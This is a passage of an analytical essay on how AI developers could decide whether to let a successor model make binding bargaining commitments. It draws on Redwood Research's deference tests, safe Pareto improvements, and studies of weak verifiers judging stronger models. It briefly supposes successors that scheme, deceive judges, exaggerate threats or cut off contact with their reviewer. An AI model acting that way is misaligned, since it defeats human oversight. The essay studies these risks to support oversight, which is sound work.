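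Redwood Research hopes that AI systems will do the same in its Basin of Good Deference, where each generation makes the next more aligned and wiser. The systems must also avoid causing catastrophes along the way. The idea extends an older one, the basin of corrigibility, in which an AI that accepts human correction well enough will help people make it more correctable. Redwood Research thinks that wisdom must also improve from one generation to the next, probably by more than it would just from making the systems more capable.

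A simple model shows what correction would have to achieve. Suppose training adds one unit to each version's demand, as before, but each version also removes a share *c* of the excess it inherited. If *f* is the excess above 50, then:

next *f* = (1 − *c*)*f* + 1

The excess approaches 1/*c*. If each version corrects 20% of what it inherits, the excess approaches 5 units and never passes version 1's limit. If each corrects 5%, the excess passes the limit at the sixth link and eventually approaches 20 units.

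Versions that have drifted a long way may also be worse at correcting themselves. Suppose the share they correct starts at 50% and falls by five percentage points for each unit of excess. A chain that begins with an excess below about 7.2 units will then settle at about 2.8, while one that begins above 7.2 will keep drifting further away. This is why Redwood Research needs the first systems to be good enough, but not perfect.

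The model assumes that every version remembers that 50 is the right figure. A version that instead treats its predecessor's demand as correct will see an excess of one unit at most, however far the chain has drifted. Under Redwood Research's plan, the AI systems would stay open to correction by a group of humans and leave long-term questions of value to them, so people might help to provide a standard that doesn't drift with the versions. But people may be too slow to catch many of the faults.

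Systems can also check one another, provided they don't all drift together. Redwood Research imagines thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI doing the equivalent of decades of human work with almost no human intervention. It worries about "memetic drift", in which the systems' aims change as they reflect and as ideas spread among them.

Correction takes time as well. Redwood Research uses the term "deference-goodness tax" for the effort needed to keep AI systems in the basin, relative to the effort needed to make them more capable. The tax could be negligible if people found lasting solutions early, or it could be ten times the effort spent on capabilities. A developer with strong competitors might not be able to make the effort required, although the AI systems could gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals. Redwood Research also recommends handing over to systems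 only slightly above the minimum ability required, which would then decide whether to build more capable ones. This resembles Armstrong's limit on each improvement.

If the first systems are good enough, Redwood Research guesses that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as a month. It assumes that people have already made sure the first systems aren't secretly working against them. It says it doesn't know how good those systems would have to be, and expects that developers won't know how much time the systems need. The systems may not know how much effort to spend on correction either, because they may find it hard to measure how well they are doing.

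If no such basin exists, Redwood Research thinks people could still hand other tasks to AI systems, but not the task of making later systems safe to rely on. People would then need a different plan, such as a pause of several decades in which humans did the alignment research.

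## Acting on the verdict when the decision is a binding commitment

Whether a developer runs the review in one step or through a chain, someone has to decide what to do with the result. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it "ratification" when people review an AI's plans before the AI carries them out. He lists it among the things a designer must settle, alongside the AI's goals, its decision theory and its way of forming beliefs. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, an AI might also have a preview function that describes its actions in advance. Bostrom saw a drawback in such reviews, because the project's sponsors might learn things about the planned future that made them less willing to accept it.

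Ratification is awkward for binding commitments because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards, and its rivals may act while the review is still going on.

### What each verdict should trigger

After an endorsement, the developer still has to ask whether the predecessor is reliable enough for the stakes. It also has to write the predecessor's conditions into the commitment. If the predecessor endorsed the 80% policy for dividing 100 units only where both sides contributed equally, the commitment needs a clause limiting the policy to those cases, because it may be impossible to add one later.

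After a refusal, the developer should hold off on the commitment and send the reviewer's objection to the successor, which may repair the argument. But each new version gives the successor another chance to find an argument that persuades the reviewer for bad reasons. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts and consider all of them when deciding how much weight to give an endorsement.

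If the reviewer returns no verdict, the developer can give it more time, teaching or outside help. The successor needs a fallback policy in the meantime, and the developer should choose it before the review starts. If the fallback is to accept any offer, a rival gains more the longer the review lasts.

The reviewer may also be unreachable. If an AI needs human approval to change its values, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests letting it adopt surrogate goals, which deflect threats, without approval when it cannot reach humans. Other narrow exceptions might be sensible too, but a successor that wanted to use one would benefit from cutting off contact with its reviewer.

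### Why stopping should need less support than acting

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes to be "conservative about saying 'yes', and listen carefully for 'no'". It would need less agreement among people to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Warnings from people's distant future selves would count for more than their positive instructions. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

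The rule suits a commitment that lasts forever, because it restricts the future to a narrow range of outcomes. But Yudkowsky's safe responses work only if the situation doesn't change in the meantime. A negotiator that suspends itself while a rival prepares to commit may resume with no options except accepting the rival's terms or fighting. Refusing to commit can therefore be as irreversible as committing. The wording of a proposal doesn't help either, because a successor can rephrase "commit now" as the warning "don't let the rival go first".

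A developer can follow the spirit of the rule by comparing how many later choices each option would leave open. If no rival is likely to act for a year, waiting leaves all of them open, and the developer should usually heed the predecessor's warning. If a rival will probably commit tomorrow, waiting may rule out more choices than a limited commitment would.

### How sure a developer needs to be

Suppose a correct commitment gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, both compared with making no commitment. Let *p* be the probability that the successor's conclusion is an advance. Committing is worthwhile on average if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

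*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

which is the same as

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*

If a wrong commitment loses 20 times what a correct one gains, committing is worthwhile only if the odds in favour of an advance are better than 20 to 1, so *p* must be above 20/21, or about 0.952. In the earlier invented example, the good reviewer endorsed 56 advances and 3 cases of drift. That makes *p* about 0.949 and the odds 18.7 to 1, just short of the threshold. Acting on such endorsements would lose about 0.07*G* per commitment on average.

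For each verdict in the same example, the last column shows how large the loss from a wrong commitment can be, relative to the gain from a correct one, before committing stops being worthwhile.

| Result of the review | Chance of an advance | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 94.9% | 18.7 times the gain |
| No review yet | 70.0% | 2.3 times the gain |
| No verdict | 57.1% | 1.3 times the gain |
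| Refused | 10.0% | One ninth of the gain |

An endorsement therefore justifies much riskier commitments than the developer could make without a review, but it doesn't justify this one. If the developer requires an endorsement before the successor may go ahead, the last two rows don't matter.

A developer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 0.949 and 0.952. If the reviewer endorsed 9% of drifted conclusions instead of 10%, its endorsement would pass, and the developer would have to plant errors in several thousand test arguments to tell those two rates apart. It would probably learn more from a second reviewer. If a reviewer with the same error rates also endorsed the conclusion, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's (as those of another copy of the predecessor wouldn't be), the odds would rise from 18.7 to 1 to about 149 to 1, making *p* about 0.993.

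*L* is usually harder to estimate than *p*. A permanent commitment may apply to rivals and situations nobody has imagined, and the developer may have to rely on the successor to estimate the damage.

### When a rival may commit first

So far, not committing has cost nothing. Now suppose that waiting has an expected cost *C*, which is the chance that a rival commits first multiplied by what the developer would lose if it did. Committing now is better than waiting if

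*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*C*

which means that *p* must be above (*L* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*). With *L* still 20 times *G*, the bar falls as follows.

| Chance that the rival commits first | Loss if it does | Expected cost of waiting | *p* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 95.2% |
| 10% | *G* | 0.1*G* | 94.8% |
| 50% | 2*G* | *G* | 90.5% |
| 50% | 10*G* | 5*G* | 71.4% |

A 10% chance of losing *G* is enough for the good reviewer's endorsement to justify acting. In the last row, the developer could act with little more confidence than it had before the review.

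These figures leave out the main reason to wait, which is that the developer may learn more. Suppose another month of review would show for certain whether the endorsed conclusion is an advance. If the rival does nothing in that time, the developer will commit only if the conclusion is an advance, for an expected gain of 0.949*G*. If the rival commits first, the developer loses *G* and its own chance to commit. Waiting is better unless the rival has more than a 52% chance of going first. Without the prospect of learning more, a 7% chance would be enough to justify committing now.

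A hurried rival also makes committing more dangerous, because it may already have bound itself without the developer's knowledge. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has already made an incompatible commitment, and that the clash would lose 20*G*. Even a policy that is certainly an advance would then lose slightly on average, since 0.95*G* − 0.05 × 20*G* is −0.05*G*. Endorsing the policy would not change this, so the reviewer has to judge the timing as well as the policy.

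The developer should also check who says that time is short. A successor that wants a quick endorsement has a reason to exaggerate the threat, and a rival may pretend to be about to commit to make its opponent rush. If both sides lower their standards because each fears the other, they are in a commitment race.

Delay can harm good commitments too. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that efforts to stop AIs from binding themselves rashly might also delay commitments that would make conflict less destructive. Surrogate goals, for instance, arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

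### Commitments that end, depend on others or can be undone

A developer with a doubtful verdict can offer the successor a weaker commitment than the one it asked for. The simplest change is to add an end date. This lowers the required *p* only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain. If a one-year commitment has a tenth of the permanent one's gain and a tenth of its loss, *L*/*G* is still 20 and *p* must still be above 95.2%. But if most of the damage from a mistake would come in later years, the one-year commitment might cut the possible loss from 20*G* to *G* and the possible gain only from *G* to *G*/5. The ratio is then 5, and *p* must be above 83.3%. However, a rival might wait for a commitment with an end date to expire.

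A commitment can also depend on what the other side does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a standard example in which two players send representatives to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player can instruct its representative to cooperate if the other's instruction is identical, and otherwise to defect. If both do this, each gets 3 points instead of the 2 from mutual defection. If only one does and the other's representative simply defects, the first player still gets 2, so it loses nothing by giving the conditional instruction.

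Conditions are more dangerous when they allow one side to back down. An AI might try to prevent a clash by committing to demand 60% unless it finds that its rival has made an incompatible commitment. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, the AI might keep its demand unconditional if it expects a rival who saw the condition to exploit it by demanding more.

The developer could also let someone cancel the commitment later, as the nobleman's wife can by agreeing to revoke his document. This is useful if the successor turns out to have made a mistake, but it gives rivals a reason to create grounds for cancellation, just as they can exploit an open-minded agent that revises its plans when it thinks of a new possibility. The grounds should therefore be hard for a rival to manufacture. For the 80% policy, an arithmetical error in the original argument would be a good reason to cancel,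 but a proposer's refusal to stop making low offers would not, because any proposer could keep making them.

A developer who partly trusts the policy might adopt it for the next 20 meetings, and only where contributions are equal and proposers know the rule. The proposers might then hold out until meeting 21, but the developer would have records of how they responded.

### The veto as a bargaining asset

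A reviewer that can refuse a deal may help the successor get a better one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that negotiators can gain from limits on what they can agree to. For example, a government can refuse a concession more credibly when its legislature has ruled that concession out.

Suppose the successor cannot accept less than 45 of the 100 units without the predecessor's approval, and the predecessor is known to withhold it. A proposer that planned to offer 30 would do better to offer 45 and keep 55. This works only if the proposer learns of the rule before making its offer and believes that the developer won't override the predecessor. If the proposer has already committed to offering 30, the veto leaves both sides with nothing. The same happens if each side has a reviewer that insists on 55, because the two minimum shares add up to 110.

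A veto can also make the successor lose deals the predecessor would have approved, for example when the review takes a week and the offer lasts a day. The developer could avoid this by having the predecessor approve a general rule in advance, such as the limits for offers of 40, 30 and 10. The successor would then need a new review only for cases the rule doesn't cover.

The test is meant to tell advances from drift, and a reviewer that refuses almost everything does this poorly, even if its stubbornness would help secure better terms. A developer that wants a firm minimum share could set it directly and keep a more discerning reviewer to judge the successor's reasoning.

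A rival that knows about the predecessor's review may also try to influence it, so that the predecessor endorses a weak commitment or rejects a strong one. The rival could publish arguments that concessions are fair, supply selected records, or make a sound policy look more alien than it is. If it obtained a copy of the predecessor, it could test these tactics on the copy first.

A secret reviewer gives the successor no bargaining advantage, so the developer could keep only part of the review secret as a defence. It could publish the minimum share and hide how the predecessor evaluates everything else. It could also tell the predecessor where each piece of evidence came from, and ask for a second verdict from a copy that hasn't seen anything the rival supplied.

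### When learning about a rival is a disadvantage

A reviewer normally judges better when it knows more, but in bargaining some knowledge can hurt the party that has it. An agent that learns its rival has bound itself to demanding 80 of 100 units may feel forced to accept the other 20. The rival would gain less from this commitment if it knew the agent couldn't learn of it before choosing.

A predecessor from before the dispute may have an advantage because it doesn't know what the rival has done. A developer can lose that advantage by giving it the successor's full case. Suppose the successor recommends accepting an offer of 20 with probability 60%, which is below the limit of 62.5%. The proposer then expects 48 units, less than it would get from an equal split. Before hearing of an actual offer, the predecessor may approve this policy to discourage low offers. If it knows that the rival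 has irrevocably offered 20, it may compare the 20 units it could get for certain by accepting with the 12 expected under the policy, and reject the policy. The argument for the policy is the same in both cases, but in the second the predecessor is reacting to a particular offer instead of judging a policy.

The developer could first ask one copy of the predecessor about the general policy, without telling it about the rival's commitments, and record its answer. The developer could then brief a second copy fully. If the first copy accepts and the second refuses, the developer knows that the rival's commitment caused the change. Deleting the second copy afterwards wouldn't undo the harm, because the developer would still know its answer, and the rival might guess that the developer had consulted it.

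To judge the 80% policy, the predecessor still needs to know how many proposers sincerely think that 40 is fair and whether proposers can foresee the responder's rule. These facts about proposers in general are probably safer to share than the commitments of one particular rival. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents who fear exploitation may have a reason to base their demands on coarse information about their counterparts rather than details. But it is hard to separate safe information from unsafe information, since a rival can also influence what the predecessor believes about proposers in general, for example by making many low offers that look sincere.

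The predecessor's ignorance of the rival's commitment also has to be believable. If the successor already knows about the commitment, it may have changed its recommendation in response before the predecessor sees anything. If the developer kept a copy of the successor from before it learned of the commitment, asking that copy to write the case would help.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

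The predecessor can judge a safe Pareto improvement with much less knowledge of how the bargaining would go. Such an improvement leaves every party at least as well off as its default way of bargaining would. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament delegates the decision to a commission because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. By default, each commission raises an army and chooses whether to demand the desert. If both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

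The parliaments can instead agree to send unarmed leaders. They tell their commissions to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by tying the commissioners' pay to the outcome. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. The table lists the real payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia, in that order.

| What the commissions choose | With armies | Under the new instructions |
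|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither parliament has to predict who will demand the desert. Each row is at least as good for both countries as before, and the first row is much better. This result assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament also makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because an unarmed Aliceland facing an armed Bobbesia would get −5.

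A predecessor reviewing a successor is in much the same position as the parliament. It delegates because the successor bargains better, and it may be unable to judge the successor's strategy. To endorse the agreement, it can compare the table row by row and check that the two games have the same structure. It then mainly has to judge whether the successor would play both games in the same way, which takes far fewer steps of reasoning than a full theory of bargaining. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that, under their assumptions, deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete. Finding one can therefore be very hard, but checking a proposed one is comparatively easy, so the successor can do the search and a weaker reviewer can check the result.

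The action threshold may be lower too. In the one equilibrium that treats both countries alike, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country expects 0.75. If the commissions behave the same way under the new instructions, each country expects 1, a gain of 0.25. If Aliceland is wrong about this, and Bobbesia's commission now always demands the desert while Aliceland's always yields, Aliceland gets 0, a loss of 0.75. In this example *L* is only three times *G*, so the parliament needs to be 75% confident instead of 95.2%.

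The approach also helps when the parties disagree about what would happen by default. In Chicken, each driver may expect to dare while the other swerves. If so, no fixed compromise looks attractive to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get around this with token games in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players first commit to what they will really do and pay for each combination of written choices. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal their choices together.

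In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, daring against a swerver gives 5 and leaves the swerver with 1, and two swervers get 3 each. The second player can also concede completely. It would never do this by choice, but it gives the first player 8. Payments let the players use that concession to share more between them. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and receives 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they actually crash only 5 times in 12, and expect −2 each. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so no outcome gets worse, and the players don't have to agree on which one to expect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outside party a contract tied to the token outcome. Under very mild assumptions, this makes safe improvements possible in nearly any game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In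 tests on random games, payments in particular made safe improvements more frequent and larger than earlier methods had. However, a predecessor would have more to check, including whether the payments and contracts could be enforced.

The parties can also keep their original plans and change only what happens if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Under renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if these clash, they compete for control without the device. Agents could also fight a simulated war and honour its result.

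A predecessor should still be careful about what it endorses. A safe improvement normally keeps the parties' original demands, including any that come from value drift. If the successor has become greedy and demands 80%, renegotiation makes the resulting conflict less destructive but doesn't make the demand fairer. The predecessor could endorse the agreement and reject the demand. It should also check that the payoffs measure what it cares about, because an improvement by the successor's values may be a loss by the predecessor's.

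Making conflict less damaging can also encourage larger demands, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two provisional conditions for preventing this. Participation independence requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the agreement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would stay out, meets the first condition but not the second.

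The developer could ask a preserved predecessor what share it would seek and compare the answer with the successor's. If the predecessor dates from before anyone proposed the agreement, its demands can't have risen in anticipation. A higher demand from the successor would not prove that the agreement caused it, because the successor might have found a good reason to ask for more. But the successor would have to give that reason to the reviewer.

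Even with honest demands, the parties may refuse to take part. Each may prefer a different safe improvement, which brings back the bargaining problem the agreement was supposed to avoid. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that agents will choose to join under certain conditions, and that the resulting agreement leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded fully to the other's demands. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the proof assumes that the agents commit independently, that they can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that they don't expect agents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards, which might be easier to arrange.

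The basic argument also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself has pointed out. An agreement that improves on every party's default isn't necessarily better than all the other strategies they could have used. If the successor's default was to threaten war, almost any peaceful arrangement would look good by comparison. The predecessor would therefore have to ask why the successor chose that default.

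## Evidence of wisdom that does not depend on the reviewer's agreement

If a reviewer is easy to persuade, its endorsement adds little to what the developer already believed. The developer needs evidence about the successor that doesn't depend on whether the reviewer finds the successor's arguments persuasive. Yudkowsky's rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, which requires this kind of evidence. He added that people may trust each part of a system and still have no reason to trust the parts working together. For example, a successor that calculates and predicts well could still bargain badly.

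A developer needs a scoring rule to tell whether a successor works better than its predecessor. Suppose each bargains over 100 units a thousand times, and the successor wins more units. It may have found a better policy or become greedy. If the predecessor also cares about fairness, the score has to include it. The developer can ask the predecessor to approve the scoring rule before anyone knows the results. This still relies on the predecessor's agreement, but the successor has made no argument that could influence it.

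### Redwood Research's behavioural tests

In a February 2026 post, Redwood Research describes tests of an AI's behavior that a developer could run before deferring to it. Redwood mostly assumes that someone has separately ruled out scheming (where an AI hides its real aims and behaves well until it can pursue them), tampered training data, and an AI that acts differently because it can tell it is in a test. A successor that deliberately concealed its drift could pass all the tests below, so they can only catch one that is unwise or has drifted without hiding it.

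One test uses unpublished conceptual research. Redwood Research mentions such work by the Center on Long-Term Risk and by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Some of this work may concern bargaining. A developer could give the successor the same starting questions and see whether it reproduces the findings or improves on them. This measures whether the successor can do specialist conceptual work without having seen the answers in training. But the findings are the conclusions of a few researchers, who may have been wrong. If the successor reaches a different conclusion, someone must decide whether it is an improvement, which is the task the developer was trying to avoid.

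A developer could also withhold an entire field from the training data, let the AI start from the field's beginnings, and compare its progress with what people have since discovered. Redwood Research suggests string theory as an example. If filtering the data is too difficult, the developer could train only on texts from before an early cutoff date. These comparisons measure whether an AI can make progress before a field has settled methods. Redwood Research expects them to allow the most thorough testing, though they might take a lot of work to set up.

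A developer might train an AI only on texts from before 1950 and see whether it derives the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published that year. People could check the derivation. But the AI might also derive the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which rests on different assumptions about a reasonable compromise. Deriving both would show mathematical talent, but not which solution an agent should bind itself to.

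Forecasts can be checked against events. In Redwood Research's version of the test, the developer doesn't train the AI to forecast, but gives it huge resources and asks for the most accurate predictions it can make about events missing from its data. A good AI might train a copy of itself to forecast, check that the copy was really trying, and combine the copy's predictions with other evidence. The test therefore measures both whether the AI can find the truth and whether it works hard to do so. If the developer trains it directly on such tasks, good results may show only that it can. A good forecaster should be better at predicting whether a rival will commit first. But a permanent commitment changes how rivals behave, perhaps in ways no earlier forecast covered, and no event will show what share is fair.

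In a work trial, the successor does the kind of work the developer wants to hand over, starting with small projects that people can check. The trials can become quite long. A developer planning to hand over work for five months could first run a one-month trial, and would then have to extrapolate to a period only five times as long. Such a trial measures whether the AI stays competent and follows its instructions over a long project. But checking the result is still slow, and the trial has to exclude very dangerous actions. A successor can practise negotiating but not making an irrevocable commitment, and rivals may behave differently when nothing is binding.

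The last test varies the quality of the oversight used in training. The developer trains several versions of an AI, some under careful judges and others under hurried or less informed ones, then has the best available judges assess them all. If the versions trained under poor oversight behave almost as well as the rest, good behaviour probably doesn't depend on someone checking it. Redwood Research would ideally like a graph for predicting behaviour from the difficulty and length of the task and the quality of the training oversight, but doubts that the measurements will be that clean. In philosophy, the developer may have no judges who are clearly better than the others. If all of them share a mistake about fairness, every version may learn it and look equally good.

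Redwood Research expects tests like these to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide high assurance. It also thinks testing will be a mess if developers have only a few months for it. For decision theory, it recommends looking directly at the AI's views and making sure they seem "reasonable or at least well argued", which again relies on a reviewer's judgement.

Good results still help, because they raise the probability, before any review, that a conclusion is an advance. If they raised it from 70% to 90% in the earlier invented example, a conclusion endorsed by the persuadable reviewer would have a 92% chance of being an advance, up from 76%. The endorsement itself would add only two percentage points, taking the probability from 90% to 92%.

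### A trial with 200 cases

A developer can also test the reviewer by giving it conclusions that people already know to be right or wrong. Two hundred cases would be enough for a small trial. The developer should first ask the reviewer each question without help and keep only the questions it gets wrong, because an advance is a conclusion the predecessor did not reach. Otherwise, a reviewer that simply compared every conclusion with its own answer would look reliable.

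The successor then writes an argument for one conclusion per question. The conclusion is right in 100 cases. In 50 it is the successor's own mistake, and in the other 50 it is a wrong answer that the developer told the successor to defend as persuasively as it can. Some of the wrong conclusions should match the reviewer's own first answer, since those are the mistakes the reviewer is most likely to share.

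The successor's own mistakes are better test material than errors the developer inserts at random. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can excel at catching random errors and still miss the errors that its generator (the model whose work it checks) tends to make.

A fresh copy of the reviewer judges each case, without knowing how many conclusions are right. It can endorse, refuse, or return no verdict, which the developer would report separately from refusal. The table gives invented results for one reviewer that, for simplicity, always endorses or refuses. The last column gives a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such trials.

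| Cases | Number | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 100 | 20 false rejections | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| Successor's own mistake | 50 | 5 false endorsements | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Wrong answer that the successor was told to defend | 50 | 15 false endorsements | 30% | 19% to 44% |

Suppose again that 70% of the successor's conclusions are advances, and that a permanent commitment requires 95.2% confidence. If the only bad conclusions are honest mistakes, an endorsement raises confidence to 94.9%. But combining the best and worst ends of the intervals gives a range of 89% to 98%, so the trial doesn't show whether the reviewer is good enough. If the successor argues for its bad conclusions as persuasively as it can, the range is 79% to 91%, which is entirely below the requirement, so the trial shows that the reviewer's endorsement isn't sufficient.

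Even a reviewer that endorsed none of the 50 wrong answers could have a true error rate of about 7%. To show that the rate was below 1%, the developer would need almost 400 cases without an error. These have to be new questions, not the same 50 put to eight copies of the reviewer.

The developer gives the same 200 cases to several earlier versions to study the effect of the capability gap. Suppose a version closer to the successor endorses 5 of the 50 persuasively defended wrong answers, compared with 15 for the reviewer in the table. If 12 cases fooled only the weaker reviewer and 2 fooled only the stronger one, chance would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. If the stronger version had endorsed 12 of the wrong answers, the difference would probably have been too small for the trial to detect.

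The developer should measure several gaps and extrapolate cautiously. Engels and colleagues modelled skill at oversight as rising with general ability but flat at both ends, where a system either can't do the task or has mastered it. Two reviewers on the same flat stretch would perform about equally well, which would make the gap look harmless.

It also helps to ask the reviewer how confident it is. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a weak checker that can accept an answer, reject it, or refer it to a stronger checker. If the weak checker's scores can be read as probabilities, the best policy is to accept high scores, reject low ones, and refer those in between. But scores can be accurate on average but useless. In the 200-case trial, a reviewer that answered "50%" every time would match the overall proportion without giving the developer any information about individual cases.

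### Earlier models judging later ones

Several recent studies have measured errors of this kind on questions with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the solutions of all 15. One pairing closely matches an endorsement test without a persuasive successor. Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B, a later model from the same family, and rejected only 17% of the wrong ones. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model.

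Even if Qwen2.5-72B had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its endorsement would have raised a solution's chance of being right from 70% to only about 74%. The comparison used problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so judges might accept wrong solutions less often on easier problems. But the same pattern appeared across subjects and for nearly all the judges. Zhou and colleagues think this is because stronger models make more coherent mistakes. A weak model often contradicts itself, while a strong one may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

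In the same study, judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which is a likely source of false rejections. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections. A predecessor that treats its own answer as the standard will wrongly reject an advance in the same way. More capable judges were generally more accurate, but extra ability helped very little on the hardest problems.

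Error rates also vary widely between judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. On other test sets, a specialised verifier accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The specialised verifier was about 30 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, compared with about 2.5 times for the language model. However, the wrong answers used to test the specialised verifier were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to catch.

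Shared ancestry may make a predecessor's endorsement even less reliable. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked models to judge only wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Models tended to accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was. A predecessor and its successor are different models, but they may share enough training to have a similar bias.

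*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another to predict errors. Stronger verifiers helped on TriviaQA, where models must recall answers without a list of options, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a stronger verifier was no more useful than one of the same size from a different family. A developer running the 200-case trial could therefore add an unrelated model as a reviewer to see whether it catches errors that the predecessor misses.

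Judges do even worse when an AI tries to deceive them. In *FormalJudge* (2026), ordinary language-model judges became much less accurate as the deceptive agents became larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and reasoning. Letting the judge reason at length did not reliably help. Adding formal checks to the judge's work kept accuracy above 90%, even when a small model judged a much larger agent.

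Long research reports are closer to what a successor might submit. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted faults in the work of AI research agents and asked other models to find them. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, scored 54.5% on faults in the agents' tool use and 47.5% on those in their final reports. Judges detected structural mistakes more easily than claims unsupported by the evidence. A single overall error rate would not show this difference, so a developer should also report the trial's results by type of fault.

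### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Suppose the successor has an excellent record on everything people can check. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how far people should defer to an AI that is more reliable than they are. On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, they should replace their own reasons with the AI's verdict. The main support for this view is the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate.

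Suppose a successor is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and its predecessor about 70%, and their errors are independent. People who always follow the successor will be right 95% of the time. If they instead side with the predecessor in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, they will be right 82.5% of the time.

But the predecessor's opinion is still informative. When the two systems agree, the successor is right 97.8% of the time, and when they disagree, 89.1%. People who must choose an answer should follow the successor in both cases, but they should make a commitment that requires 95.2% confidence only when the systems agree. Someone who ignored the predecessor's opinion would be 95% confident every time and would never commit.

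Lange rejects preemptionism for other reasons. An AI may not have considered everything its user knows, but its past success encourages the user to assume that it has. People who rely on AI for most of their information may also find it hard to notice when that information has become unreliable. Someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained answer has nothing left to reason from. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which people treat the AI's verdict as a weighty reason and add it to their own.

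In Lange's detailed version, people defer to a reliable AI by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question is outside the domain where the AI has been validated, the AI shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the AI plausibly did not consider some of the user's evidence. This view is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The list does not include mere disagreement from a much weaker predecessor, although the example above shows that such disagreement can matter.

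Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference. Some medical-imaging systems come close because they do a narrow task, have passed rigorous clinical tests, and let doctors question odd results. The rule also requires people to stay skilled enough to notice when an exception applies, and human overseers may lose their skills if they always defer. A preserved copy of the predecessor would keep its skills, but they would fall further behind with each new successor.

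A record on checkable questions covers a bargaining commitment only if the developer defines the validated domain broadly enough. In the argument for the 80% policy, a strong record in arithmetic and forecasting would cover the calculations and part of the factual claims, but not the two judgements about fairness and refusal. Under Lange's rule, people should withhold deference on those two judgements.

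A successor's strong record in other subjects makes it less likely that a surprising conclusion is a blunder, because some of the same skills matter in every subject. An AI that notices hidden assumptions in a proof may also notice them in an argument about fairness, and one whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time has shown that it can judge its own uncertainty. But the record may not help a developer distinguish drift from an advance. Suppose a successor reaches a surprising conclusion about fairness, and the developer initially thinks it is equally likely to be a blunder, a result of drift, or an advance. If the record rules out a blunder but provides no other evidence, drift and an advance are each 50% likely.
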